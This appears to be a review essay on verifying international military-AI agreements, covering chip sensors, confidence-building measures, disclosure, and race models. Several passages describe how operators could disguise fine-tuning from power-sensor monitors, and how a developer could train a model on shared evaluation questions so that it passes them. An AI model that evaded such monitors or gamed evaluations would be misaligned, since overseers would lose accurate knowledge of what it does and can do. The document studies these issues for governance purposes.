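Most technical work on AI verification starts with chips because they are physical objects that inspectors can count. In 2023, Baker linked this idea to the record of nuclear verification, building on a technical proposal that Yonadav Shavit published at about the same time. Baker suggested that the specialised chips used for very large training runs should contain a verification mechanism, such as a log of their activity that shows any tampering. Inspectors would confirm that the chips were where their owners had declared and that the mechanism was intact.

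Baker was cautiously optimistic. He found no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans, though few states had seriously tried to cheat them. Earlier systems had failed. Iraq came close to building a nuclear weapon in secret because its inspection agreement covered only declared facilities. Some of the work took place in buildings next to those that inspectors were visiting. States then strengthened the rules. Baker recommends a similar course for AI, starting with a limited system that governments can extend when they have the political will.

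Baker also has an answer to the disclosure problem. Inspectors under the New START treaty had to count the warheads on a missile without learning their design, so the host country placed a soft cover over them. Baker thinks similar methods are possible for chips, but his optimism depends on someone inventing them.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) develop the idea in much more detail in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Their plan has to establish that a state's declared computing is what the state claims it is, and that the state has no large undeclared computing. To check a declared training run, the developer would give a trusted cluster of computers its code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals. The cluster would repeat randomly chosen parts of the training and check whether it got the same weights. Sensors on the original chips would estimate the total work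 they had done. If the declared runs accounted for all of that work, the chips would have had no time for another large run.

The plan combines six sources of evidence: features built into chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, staff interviews, and national intelligence. Governments could use the last three fairly soon. Baker and colleagues warn that a determined state could probably get around the technical measures until research advances considerably.

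Other proposals address particular parts of the problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device", a counterpart to the gate at Votkinsk, that would record a cluster's network traffic for later checking. This proposal does not deal with undeclared computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that checks how the owner uses the chip. This design might also let rivals test a model's capabilities without revealing either the model or the test. Human inspectors remain important in most schemes, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists them in seven of the eight proposals it compares.

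Researchers have recently begun to test the sensors. Measuring the electricity that enters a building is not enough to identify AI training, because climate simulations and financial modelling can produce a similar pattern, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). Measuring a single chip reveals more. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cable of one Nvidia H200 and recorded five-second samples. Their software distinguished training, ordinary use of a model and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before. Light fine-tuning, which changes only a small part of a model, was the hardest activity to detect when the operator tried to disguise it. The software at first caught between 48 and 88 percent of these cases, depending on the model,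 and at least 98 percent after they added another rule.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried a different method on the same type of chip. He recorded the chip's supply current during permitted work and had software flag anything unlike it. The monitor caught all 188 hidden episodes of training in a day-long test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But it could fail without warning if the operator secretly ran some training while the verifier was making the original recording.

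Each experiment used one chip, and Kimpson's model was tiny by current standards. If every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, the cluster would produce more than 1,100 an hour. That is a crude extrapolation from a single alarm, and a verifier could combine the signals from many chips. But nobody has yet shown how well this works in a full data centre.

### Why proof about a training run leaves fine-tuning open

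Suppose all these tools worked and an inspector could prove that a company had trained its logistics model on port schedules and customs records, using the declared chips. That proof would not cover a copy that the army later fine-tuned on its own data.

The main obstacle is the difference in scale between large clusters and smaller training projects. A cluster of 10,000 chips running for 90 days provides 21.6 million chip-hours. If sensors could account for these to within an assumed 1 percent, up to 216,000 chip-hours could go unexplained. The further training of the 70-billion-parameter SEA-LION model took about 76,000 chip-hours, so nearly three such projects could fit within that margin. The project for the 9-billion-parameter model took 1,350 chip-hours, so 160 projects of that size could fit.

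Baker and colleagues limit their plan to computing that occupies thousands of chips for several months. Under this plan, a state might prove that 90 percent of a model's training data followed the rules but not that all of it did, because adding the rest would take only a small amount of computing. They say their methods might verify limits on military models, but caution that small-scale AI may often be enough for narrow military tasks.

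Probes on individual chips could detect smaller jobs, provided the agreement banned all training on those chips. If it allowed civilian fine-tuning, the probes would not be enough, because measuring the current in a power cable does not show whether the training data describe containers or ammunition. Inspectors would have to examine the data to find out, but the army's supply records are among the secrets it most wants to protect.

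The army could also do the work elsewhere. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that running a model takes relatively few chips, so inspectors could be confident about how a state uses its models only if they monitored nearly all relevant clusters. The same applies to fine-tuning, which can need just as few chips. Large training runs may also become harder to find. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that better distributed training methods could let a state combine many small clusters that inspectors had excluded as harmless.

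The sealed chips that Petrie and colleagues propose might solve part of this problem. They could encrypt a model so that only other approved devices could run it, which would prevent an army from taking a usable copy to an unmonitored computer. This might work for future models whose developers had kept the weights on such chips from the start, but not for open-weight models already in circulation.

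### Premises from 2024 that no longer hold

Some of Hickey's reasoning depends on conditions that have changed since July 2024. He wrote that every company producing frontier models was American, so their usage policies somewhat restrained military applications. He also expected the high cost of training to keep the number of developers small, which would simplify coordination. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek now build highly capable models and publish the weights of many of them. American usage policies do not bind these companies, and no company can monitor how an army uses downloaded weights.

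This makes an agreement between governments more necessary, but it also lets outsiders inspect models in a way that Hickey did not expect. American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model, fine-tune it and examine it for as long as they like without any treaty, but they still cannot examine the version that the Chinese armed forces have adapted.

Hickey also described the models of 2024 as very limited in the harm they could cause. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Rivals have a stronger shared reason to agree on red lines when models are more dangerous. But the test results also become more sensitive, since a detailed report on what a model can do in biology or cyber operations may be useful to an attacker.

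His proposal to track chip-making equipment is also weaker now. In 2024, only the Dutch company ASML could make the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that the most advanced chips require, so he thought inspectors could track the machines by starting with a short list of buyers. Chinese manufacturers now produce AI chips with older equipment, which a register of ASML's newest machines would not cover.

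## The view that states should begin with confidence-building measures

Some writers argue that states can reduce the risk of a war that neither side wants, even though nobody can yet verify how a rival has fine-tuned a model. Suppose a bridge closes, and the army's logistics model reroutes forty ammunition trains through a town near the border. The rival sees the trains by satellite but doesn't know why they are there. Inspecting the model's weights for a year would not explain them, but a phone call might settle the matter that afternoon.

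The United States and the Soviet Union reasoned this way after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. According to *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, both accepted that war might come but wanted any war to result from a deliberate decision rather than an accident or a misunderstanding. They made two agreements that did not require either side to give up weapons. The first, in 1963, set up a hotline between their leaders. The second, the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, regulated dangerous manoeuvres between their ships.

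In 2023, OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California held a workshop on which confidence-building measures would suit foundation models, with participants from AI companies, government, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reports the results. It argues that voluntary measures are easier to negotiate than treaties, and that states can revise or drop them as the technology changes. Such measures can also cover models that do not count as weapons, which the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons mostly leave out.

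Supporters of confidence-building measures add that research on making models safer is largely separate from research on making them more capable, so rivals could share their safety research and keep their capabilities research to themselves. The two are harder to separate in military use. CNAS warns that a state which learns from its rival how to test military AI properly may field more effective military AI. The rival therefore has to decide whether it would rather face reliable systems or accident-prone ones.

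### The measures proposed in 2023

A *hotline* mainly reduces doubt about what a state intends. Shoker and colleagues recall that in 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's Aegis system first identified the airliner as a military aircraft and later corrected itself, but the crew kept to the first reading. When people and machines share a decision, an outsider can hardly tell which of them made a mistake, and a state could use the hotline to explain. But the call would reveal almost nothing about what the state's model can do. A state could also describe a deliberate attack as a malfunction to gain a few hours, or it could decline to answer. In February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from the American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Some researchers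 thought Chinese officers believed that such channels encourage brazen behaviour, while another thought the officers feared blame for passing on bad news.

*Incident sharing* would have states or companies report failures and near misses, as airlines do. These reports would reveal part of what a model can do by showing where it is unreliable, but they would rarely show what it could do after further training or what its owner plans. Workshop participants did not settle what counts as an incident. It might be the discovery that a model can help design a toxic agent, or a large disinformation campaign that uses known abilities. A state could report its trivial faults, hide the serious ones and study its rivals' reports for weaknesses to exploit. Participants suggested anonymous reports and a trusted third party to collect them, but that party would need money and staff.

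*Model and system cards* describe a model's intended uses, limitations and red-teaming results. They give the most direct information about current capabilities, and outsiders can read them without access to the model. However, cards often describe the base model, while the public can use only a version that the developer has trained further, so outsiders cannot easily repeat the tests. Outsiders would also learn nothing about the army's copy from a card for the commercial logistics model. Shoker and colleagues note that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or understate what their models can do. A state might exaggerate to deter an attack, or understate to avoid pressure for limits.

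A state that considers cards too revealing could publish its procedures instead. It could describe how it tests military systems, list the capabilities that need extra approval, or name the officials who give that approval.

*Content provenance* is the record of where an image, video or text came from. In March 2022, a fake video showed Volodymyr Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. A cryptographic record attached to a file can show which camera or model produced it and who edited it. A watermark is a hidden pattern in a model's output that software can detect. These tools help a government check whether a threatening message really came from its rival, which removes one source of doubt about the rival's intentions. They don't help it assess the rival's capabilities. Watermarks are also easy to defeat. Saving an image as a compressed JPEG file removes some of them, and a forger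 can add one to genuine footage to make it look artificial. States that want to deny responsibility for their actions have little reason to label their output, but a government can start signing its own official statements without waiting for others.

*Joint red-teaming* would let people from several countries probe a model together. Shoker and colleagues point to Locked Shields, a cyber-defence exercise hosted by a NATO centre that drew more than 2,000 experts from 32 countries in 2022. Joint red-teaming could reduce uncertainty about what a model can do, and also about adaptation if the host let visitors fine-tune the model, though they would still lack the army's data. It would not reveal the owner's plans. As in Hickey's digital version of Open Skies, the host could present a weakened model, and the visitors could take home a list of its flaws. NATO members also trust one another far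 more than the United States and China do, and it is unclear whether rivals could test together without giving away secrets.

In a *table-top exercise*, officials talk through an invented crisis and learn how another government might respond, whom it would call and which events would alarm it. The exercise doesn't require access to a model or provide information about one. A delegation could pretend that its government would show more restraint than it intends to, or look for gaps in the other side's emergency procedures. Shoker and colleagues concede that even simulations are hard to organise where trust is low.

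The last proposal is to *share datasets and evaluations*. Companies in different countries could use the same questions to test whether their models refuse to help with chemical weapons. This would make their results easier to compare, which would help states judge current capabilities. But a refusal shows only that a model declines to answer, and fine-tuning can remove it. Shared questions also don't show how a state plans to use its models. A developer could train its model on the questions so that it passes, and a well-made set of dangerous questions might help someone who wants to do harm. American arms-export rules restrict sharing some technical information with foreigners, so many companies test only with material the rules do not cover.

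The listed measures do little to address fine-tuning on secret data. Only joint red-teaming could help, and only if the host grants unusually generous access. Most of the others give rivals information about a government's intentions or about models that are already public.

### What governments said in UNIDIR's survey

The workshop's proceedings name authors from companies, universities and research institutes. The United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) put its own list of measures to governments. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 report by Puscas that shares its main title with the proceedings, describes a closed meeting in late May of that year. Delegates from selected member states in all of the United Nations' regional groups scored each measure from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and expected impact.

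| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Publish best practices for testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Support exchanges between scientists outside government | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hold regular military talks on scenarios that could escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Agree on principles for particular high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how the state reviews the legality of AI weapons | 3.0 | 3.3 |
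| Adopt a code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Create a new international forum on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Create a UN expert group on these measures | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Delegates found writing a national strategy the most acceptable measure, but a rival would learn little from it about any particular model. They expected the greatest impact from agreed principles for high-risk uses, such as a promise not to use AI in certain settings. Puscas suggests that this measure scored lower for acceptability because it implies a political commitment. Military talks scored well for both acceptability and expected impact, and they commit a government only to talking. Delegates were also more willing to pay for training other countries' weapons reviewers, which scored 3.3 for acceptability, than to publish how their own reviews work.

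Puscas presents these results as illustrative. She does not give the number of votes, and the meeting's rules forbade naming the states that took part, so the scores do not show what the United States or China would accept. Small differences between scores mean little, because if twenty delegates voted, one switching from a 2 to a 4 would move an average by 0.1. The survey covered AI in general, with no item on fine-tuned foundation models.

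Delegates were reluctant to create new bodies partly for practical reasons. Some worried about duplicating existing talks, and small delegations may lack the staff to attend another series of meetings.

### Advance notice of military exercises

A large military exercise can look like preparation for an invasion. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, 35 states agreed to notify one another at least 21 days before exercises of more than 25,000 troops. The commitment was not legally binding and included no right of inspection.

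In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a very large exercise, Zapad-81, but left out details that the Final Act called for, including the number of troops. The Reagan administration later called this a violation. States tightened the rules in the Stockholm Document of 1986, which lowered the threshold for notification to 13,000 troops, doubled the notice period to 42 days and allowed inspections that the host could not refuse. American officers carried out the first such inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk. The Vienna Document of 1990 added a yearly exchange of military information, and its 1999 version limited how often states could hold their largest exercises.

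The sequence supports the claim that modest voluntary steps can grow into stricter ones. It is harder to show that the notices themselves prevented a war, because relations between the blocs were improving in the late 1980s for other reasons. In a more recent case that CNAS cites, agreements between India and China on their disputed border did not prevent clashes in 2020, but both armies generally kept to the rule against using firearms, which probably reduced deaths.

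Notices of exercises are useful because other states can compare them with what they see. If a government announces 15,000 troops and satellites show 60,000, its neighbours learn that the notice was false. Once notice is routine, an unannounced movement is a warning. A state could likewise announce that its logistics model will direct rail movements in an exercise on given dates and routes. The rival could watch the trains and would find them less alarming. Advance notice of fine-tuning would be much less useful, because nobody abroad could see which data the army used.

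### Yearly declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for AI, because civilian and military biology are also hard to tell apart. In 1986 its members agreed to exchange information in place of verification. By 15 April each year (BWC Implementation Support Unit, *How to submit*), they are supposed to declare certain laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual outbreaks of disease, past weapons programmes and vaccine factories.

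For most of the history of the Biological Weapons Convention's confidence-building measures, fewer than half of the members sent a return in a given year, and the share reached about half only in the early 2020s. The convention had 189 members by May 2025, according to CBW Events, which reports on the treaty's meetings, so even at a rate of 60 percent, about 75 states would send no return. Puscas reports that some states lack trained staff, but that unwillingness is the bigger and more persistent problem.

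A return may also be false. The Soviet Union began filing declarations in 1987 while it ran a huge secret biological weapons programme, which Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Puscas notes more innocent errors: officials may run out of time or fail to coordinate with other agencies, and states may declare no major change while their biotechnology industries advance quickly. Shearer, Potter and colleagues, in *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, add that few people analyse the returns and that access to many of them is restricted. Nobody can therefore say with much confidence what proportion are accurate. Because a gap in a return may reflect either a hidden programme or an overworked civil servant, a scheme meant to reduce suspicion can increase it.

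The forms had also not changed since 2011, according to a United Nations transcript of a meeting in August 2025. An AI declaration form drafted in 2011 would have had no entry for large language models. States would have to update such a form every year or so, and a reluctant government could object each time.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* says states have failed to agree on how to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention because both governments and private companies are involved, research skills have spread worldwide, and biology is dual-use. It predicts that agreeing on verification will be even harder for military AI.

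### Whether voluntary disclosure is only cheap talk

Game theorists call a statement *cheap talk* when the speaker loses nothing by making it, it binds nobody and it cannot be checked. A state planning an attack would promise restraint as readily as a peaceful one, so its rival should learn nothing from the promise. The Soviet declarations on biology seem to support this.

The reply is that some disclosures are harder to fake than others. Let p be the chance that a careful state would make a certain disclosure and q the chance that a reckless one would. A rival that sees the disclosure should revise its estimate as follows:

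odds that the state is careful, afterwards = odds beforehand × p/q

Suppose the rival thinks it equally likely that officers check every order from the army's logistics model or that they let it run trains unsupervised. The army then announces that officers are in charge. A careful army and a reckless one would each say this 90 percent of the time, so p/q is 1 and the odds stay even. Now suppose the army invites foreign observers to an exercise and lets them choose when to ask an officer to overrule the model. A careful army might offer this 80 percent of the time and a reckless one 20 percent. The ratio is 4, so the rival should now put the chance that the army is careful at 80 percent. (These numbers are invented.)

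The two probabilities can differ because the disclosure is costly. CNAS argues that a state's public statements about the importance of testing military AI are more persuasive when it also invests heavily in testing institutions, since a government indifferent to accidents would have little reason to spend the money. Statements that plainly conflict with a state's conduct "ring hollow" and can weaken the norm they were meant to promote.

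A disclosure can also be credible because others can check it. A developer that publishes a system card for an open-weight model knows that foreign testers can repeat the tests, so a false card may soon embarrass it. The most credible cards therefore describe models that a rival could have examined anyway. These cards still save the rival some work and show whether the developer tends to tell the truth.

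The same reasoning applies to the phone call about the trains. The rival has little reason to believe a caller who says only that the movement is harmless. But if the caller says that a particular bridge has closed and that the trains will turn west by six o'clock, the rival can check by photographing the bridge and watching the junction.

Silence is harder to interpret than the formula suggests. In the example, an army that offers no visit looks reckless, but a careful army may refuse because its depots hold other secrets. Saddam Hussein similarly kept inspectors out of his palaces partly to protect himself. Honest disclosures can also go out of date. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas 2022), the framing paper for UNIDIR's project, lists deception, selective implementation and changes of course after shifts in domestic politics among the common problems with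 such measures.

### Proposals from 2025 and 2026

Recent proposals try to make disclosures easier to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, a 2026 position paper by two researchers at an American national laboratory, accepts that the time may not be right for AI arms control, because governments are still working out what they want from the technology. It treats confidence-building measures as the other tool. Because companies and states check their own AI commitments, it calls for research into checks by several parties. Rivals would first agree which parts of a system they could share for inspection, such as the weights, code, training data or logs.

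CBW Events reports that members of the Biological Weapons Convention were negotiating in 2025 over a draft that included possible legally binding measures. The convention's yearly declarations have thus existed for almost four decades without becoming a system of verification, while notices of military exercises gained mandatory inspections within eleven years. Politics may explain part of the difference, but it was also easier to count soldiers in a field than to judge the purpose of a laboratory.

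The 2026 paper also recommends that governments agree on how they will communicate about AI failures before they deploy autonomous weapons. During a crisis, officials normally explain what went wrong and promise to prevent it from happening again. They may be unable to do either for an AI system, because its developers cannot say why it failed or guarantee that it will not fail again. The AI-incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 could face this problem. An honest official using it might know that the army's model had sent the trains to the border by mistake, but have no explanation that the other side could check.

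## The view that secrecy and a lead protect better than disclosure

Governments often behave as if rivals were safer knowing less about each other, contrary to the assumption behind inspections, joint tests and yearly declarations. An army that has fine-tuned a logistics model on its own supply records may never want its rival to find out how good the model is. It may also hope to stay so far ahead that the rival's opinion hardly matters.

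### The case for staying silent and staying ahead

One argument for secrecy is that disclosure helps a rival catch up. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, cite an estimate that spying sped up the Soviet atomic bomb by a year or two. They add that a state may not even want to show that a new technology works, because doing so could draw others into the race. Foundation models are more vulnerable to spying than bombs, because a spy who copies the weights has the finished product.

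Disclosure can also help a rival attack. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, writes that states may conceal their capabilities when revealing them would leave them vulnerable or spoil a first strike. If a test report showed that the army's logistics model plans badly when two bridges close at once, a rival could use it to choose which bridges to bomb. The army's government would also be in a weaker position in negotiations, because the rival would know it had little to fear.

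A large lead seems to offer safety without anyone else's cooperation. Vladimir Putin said in 2017 that whoever leads in AI "will be the ruler of the world". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that because AI systems can help to build better ones, "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, quote this passage, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI on the possibility of doing a decade's research in a year or a month. Neither executive was arguing for secrecy there, but if they are right, a leading state that accepted monitoring would be warning its rival of a very valuable advantage.

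Daley concedes that such a leader would have little reason to accept monitoring, and adds that disclosure may reassure or destabilise depending on how decisive states expect the race to be. Game theorists have tried to work out when disclosure reassures and when it destabilises.

### A race in which knowledge raises the danger

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model a race between several teams, which could be companies or states, to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

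The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever caused it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e is *enmity*. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill mostly decides the race, but when µ is low, a team can gain a lot by skimping on safety.

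Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: no team knows any team's capability, including its own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. They look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice. With two teams, the winner's safety is as follows, up to a maximum of 1.

| What the teams know | Winner's safety |
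|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / 2e |
| Only their own | c / (1 + e) |
| Both capabilities | gap between the teams / e |

Suppose enmity is 0.5, and both teams know that the leader's capability is 1.2 and the laggard's is 1.1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.3, the laggard could win by choosing slightly less than 0.2, for a payoff of almost 0.2. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.15 to the laggard (a 30 percent chance of avoiding disaster times 0.5). The laggard would therefore undercut the leader, and the leader would have to cut its own precautions to stay in front. They stop when the leader's safety is 0.2, because the laggard would have to go below 0.1 to overtake and can get 0.1 by staying behind. The leader then wins, with an 80 percent chance of disaster.

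If the gap is wider, with the laggard's capability at only 0.6, the laggard would have to take such large risks to win that it does better by letting a careful leader finish. The leader can then choose complete safety.

| Laggard's capability | Gap | Chance of disaster if each team knows only its own capability | Chance of disaster if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 20% | 20% |
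| 0.6 | 0.6 | 20% | 0% |

Knowledge makes the narrow race much more dangerous and the wide one safer. Which effect is larger on average depends on enmity and on µ. The formulas for two teams give these average chances of disaster:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Both known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
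| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in every row. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, although it is slightly safer than private knowledge when enmity and µ are both low. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones cut corners, so the winner is reckless only if both teams are weak. When they know both teams' capabilities, two strong teams will also cut corners if their capabilities are close. Weak pairs and close pairs both become rarer as µ rises, but close pairs do so more slowly, so public knowledge is more dangerous at high µ.

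The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports secrecy less than it first seems to. Teams in the model are safest when they know neither their rivals' capability nor their own, and a government can't make itself ignorant of its own capability by classifying its test results. A wide lead brings complete safety only because the laggard can see it. If the leader hides its lead, the laggard has no reason to give up, and the leader doesn't know that it could slow down without losing. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can prevent rivals from building the trust needed for an agreement.

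### When luck matters

In this race the team with the highest score always wins, however small its margin. Emery-Xu and colleagues relax that assumption. If k is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1's chance of beating state 2 is

exp(mk₁) / [exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)]

The number m is the race's *decisiveness*. At m = 1, a state with a lead of 0.2 wins only 55 percent of the time, so luck matters almost as much as effort. With the same lead, it wins 73 percent of the time at m = 5 and 98 percent at m = 20. As m rises without limit, the race becomes the one Armstrong and colleagues described.

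In a simulation with high enmity (0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when decisiveness (m) is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above that. When decisiveness is low, a state gains little by cutting corners, so two states that know they are close have much less reason to do it. States that know they are far apart compete less. Under private knowledge, a weak state keeps taking risks because it fears being behind. Complete ignorance is again at least as safe as private knowledge.

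Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the theory with Cold War races. In 1957 Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping that the Americans would decide they were too far behind to compete. Nobody in Washington could check the claim, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of missiles as early as 1959. The United States built faster. When it discovered the mistake in 1961, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible disclosure by the Soviet Union might have prevented this race.

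Sputnik is their example of the opposite effect. The satellite's launch in October 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own four months later. By contrast, South Africa secretly assembled six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990 without setting off a race. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it. South Africa is an awkward example of a close competitor because it was far behind both superpowers, and Khrushchev combined secrecy with a bluff.

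A race can also become more decisive as it goes on. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the United States could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb. It later carried out the first test even though some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that openness is better early in a technology's development and secrecy is better near the end.

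To use this advice, a government would have to know which stage it had reached. In 2023 Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that excitement about language models could lead states to take needless risks, since experts thought transformative AI was decades away. Two years later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that most leading AI companies were planning for AI systems that do AI research by themselves. If a government believes the companies, it will think the race is more decisive than a government that doesn't believe them. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that both sides agree on m, but suggest that a state might cut corners just because it thinks its rival believes m is high.

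The results also get worse when the loser's precautions matter. If both states test or deploy dangerous systems, each receives only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it invests less in caution. This case seems closer to that of foundation models, which many armed forces can adapt and use at once.

A lead is less reassuring when rivals are very hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a study of races for risky technologies, finds that a laggard holds back until it catches up if the rivals are only moderately adversarial or the laggard is not very capable. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report from this line of research that a larger gap makes the race riskier when enmity is high. A leader could offer the laggard something in return for restraint. In *The IAEA Solution*, the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in exchange. This requires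 the leader to reveal some of what it knows, though it can choose which part.

All these races leave out much of what worries governments about a fine-tuned military model. In them, the disaster is an accident that hurts everyone, but governments also fear that a rival will use its model against them deliberately. The races also assume that each state's capability is a single fixed number. An army that can retrain its model next week may not know its own capability, and its rival may be comparing itself with a version that no longer exists.

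### Why states choose to keep rivals guessing

War is costly, so two governments that agreed on how it would end could both do better by settling beforehand. Fearon asks why states sometimes fight anyway. In his example, two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each of them $20. If each is sure it would win, each values war at $80 and won't accept less, so no division of the $100 can satisfy both. If both thought the chances were even, war would be worth only $30 to each, and both would prefer any split that gave each of them more than that.

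The two states could therefore gain by sharing what they know about their forces. But each also wants a good bargain, so a weak state may exaggerate its strength to win concessions, and a strong one may hide its strength to keep the advantage of surprise. Fearon shows that talk alone leaves the risk of war unchanged, and that expensive signals, such as mobilising troops, can even raise it.

Japan faced this problem in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, and they refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence on Russian weaknesses and knew how much its own army had improved. The Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about the army's quality, and explaining the plan of attack would have made it less likely to work. Most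 historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise. Secrecy improved Japan's chances of winning, but it also contributed to a war that neither government especially wanted.

States also create uncertainty about their capabilities on purpose. *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets and can invest in arms before bargaining. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about exactly how much it bought, even though this creates a risk of war.

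In the logistics model example, the rival ends up unsure which version the army bought, roughly because neither certain belief can last. If the rival were certain that the army had bought the best possible version, it would make large concessions, and the army could save money by buying a poor version and still get them. If the rival were certain that the version was poor, it would concede little, and the army could gain by secretly buying the better one.

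States choose this kind of secrecy even though they have ways to communicate. Lindsey (2015) observes in *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* that soldiers and leaders have found many ways to reveal their capabilities credibly without much sacrifice. A visit like those in Hickey's digital version of Open Skies could show a rival how good the army's logistics model is, but the army might still prefer to keep the rival uncertain.

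### When ignorance invites an attack

Opponents of secrecy reply that a government that doesn't know what its rival has often prepares for the worst. Albert Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. The United States followed the same reasoning on a larger scale in its missile programme of the late 1950s.

Ignorance can also lead to war. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) considers a state that could invest in weapons that would shift the balance of power. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive war deters the state from investing, and peace prevails. If the state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to complete it and present its rival with a fait accompli. The rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence. The paper applies this argument to the Iraq War of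 2003. American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt, which fits the argument well.

Duck of Minerva, a blog on international relations, stresses the importance of timing. New weapons take time to affect the military balance, and a rival can strike before they do. Fine-tuning could make that delay very short. An army would still need time to put a new logistics model to use, but a model for cyber operations might be ready at once. The rival might then have to choose between attacking on thin evidence and waiting until it was too late. Few governments would start a war over a rival's better logistics, so the danger is greatest for abilities that threaten a state's survival, such as finding its mobile nuclear launchers.

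Transparency doesn't always stop preventive wars either. In Fearon's account, states that fully agree about their relative strength can still fight because they cannot trust each other to keep a bargain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that such commitment problems are the larger danger as a state approaches superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Seeing exactly how strong a rival would soon become might lead a government to attack.

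Debs and Monteiro's reassuring result depends on a state being able to call off its investment once its rival objects. They distinguish such investments from ordinary economic growth, which also shifts power. AI progress may be closer to growth, because much of it comes from companies serving civilian customers, and a government can cancel a missile program far more easily than it can stop its software industry from improving.

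### Leads that nobody can measure

Eric Drexler doubts that a state could ever know its lead was large enough to rely on. In *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, he notes that even experts disagree about what current systems can do. New algorithms keep reducing the computing power developers need, so counting chips may give a misleading picture of a state's capabilities. As AI takes over more of the research, progress may become faster and harder to predict.

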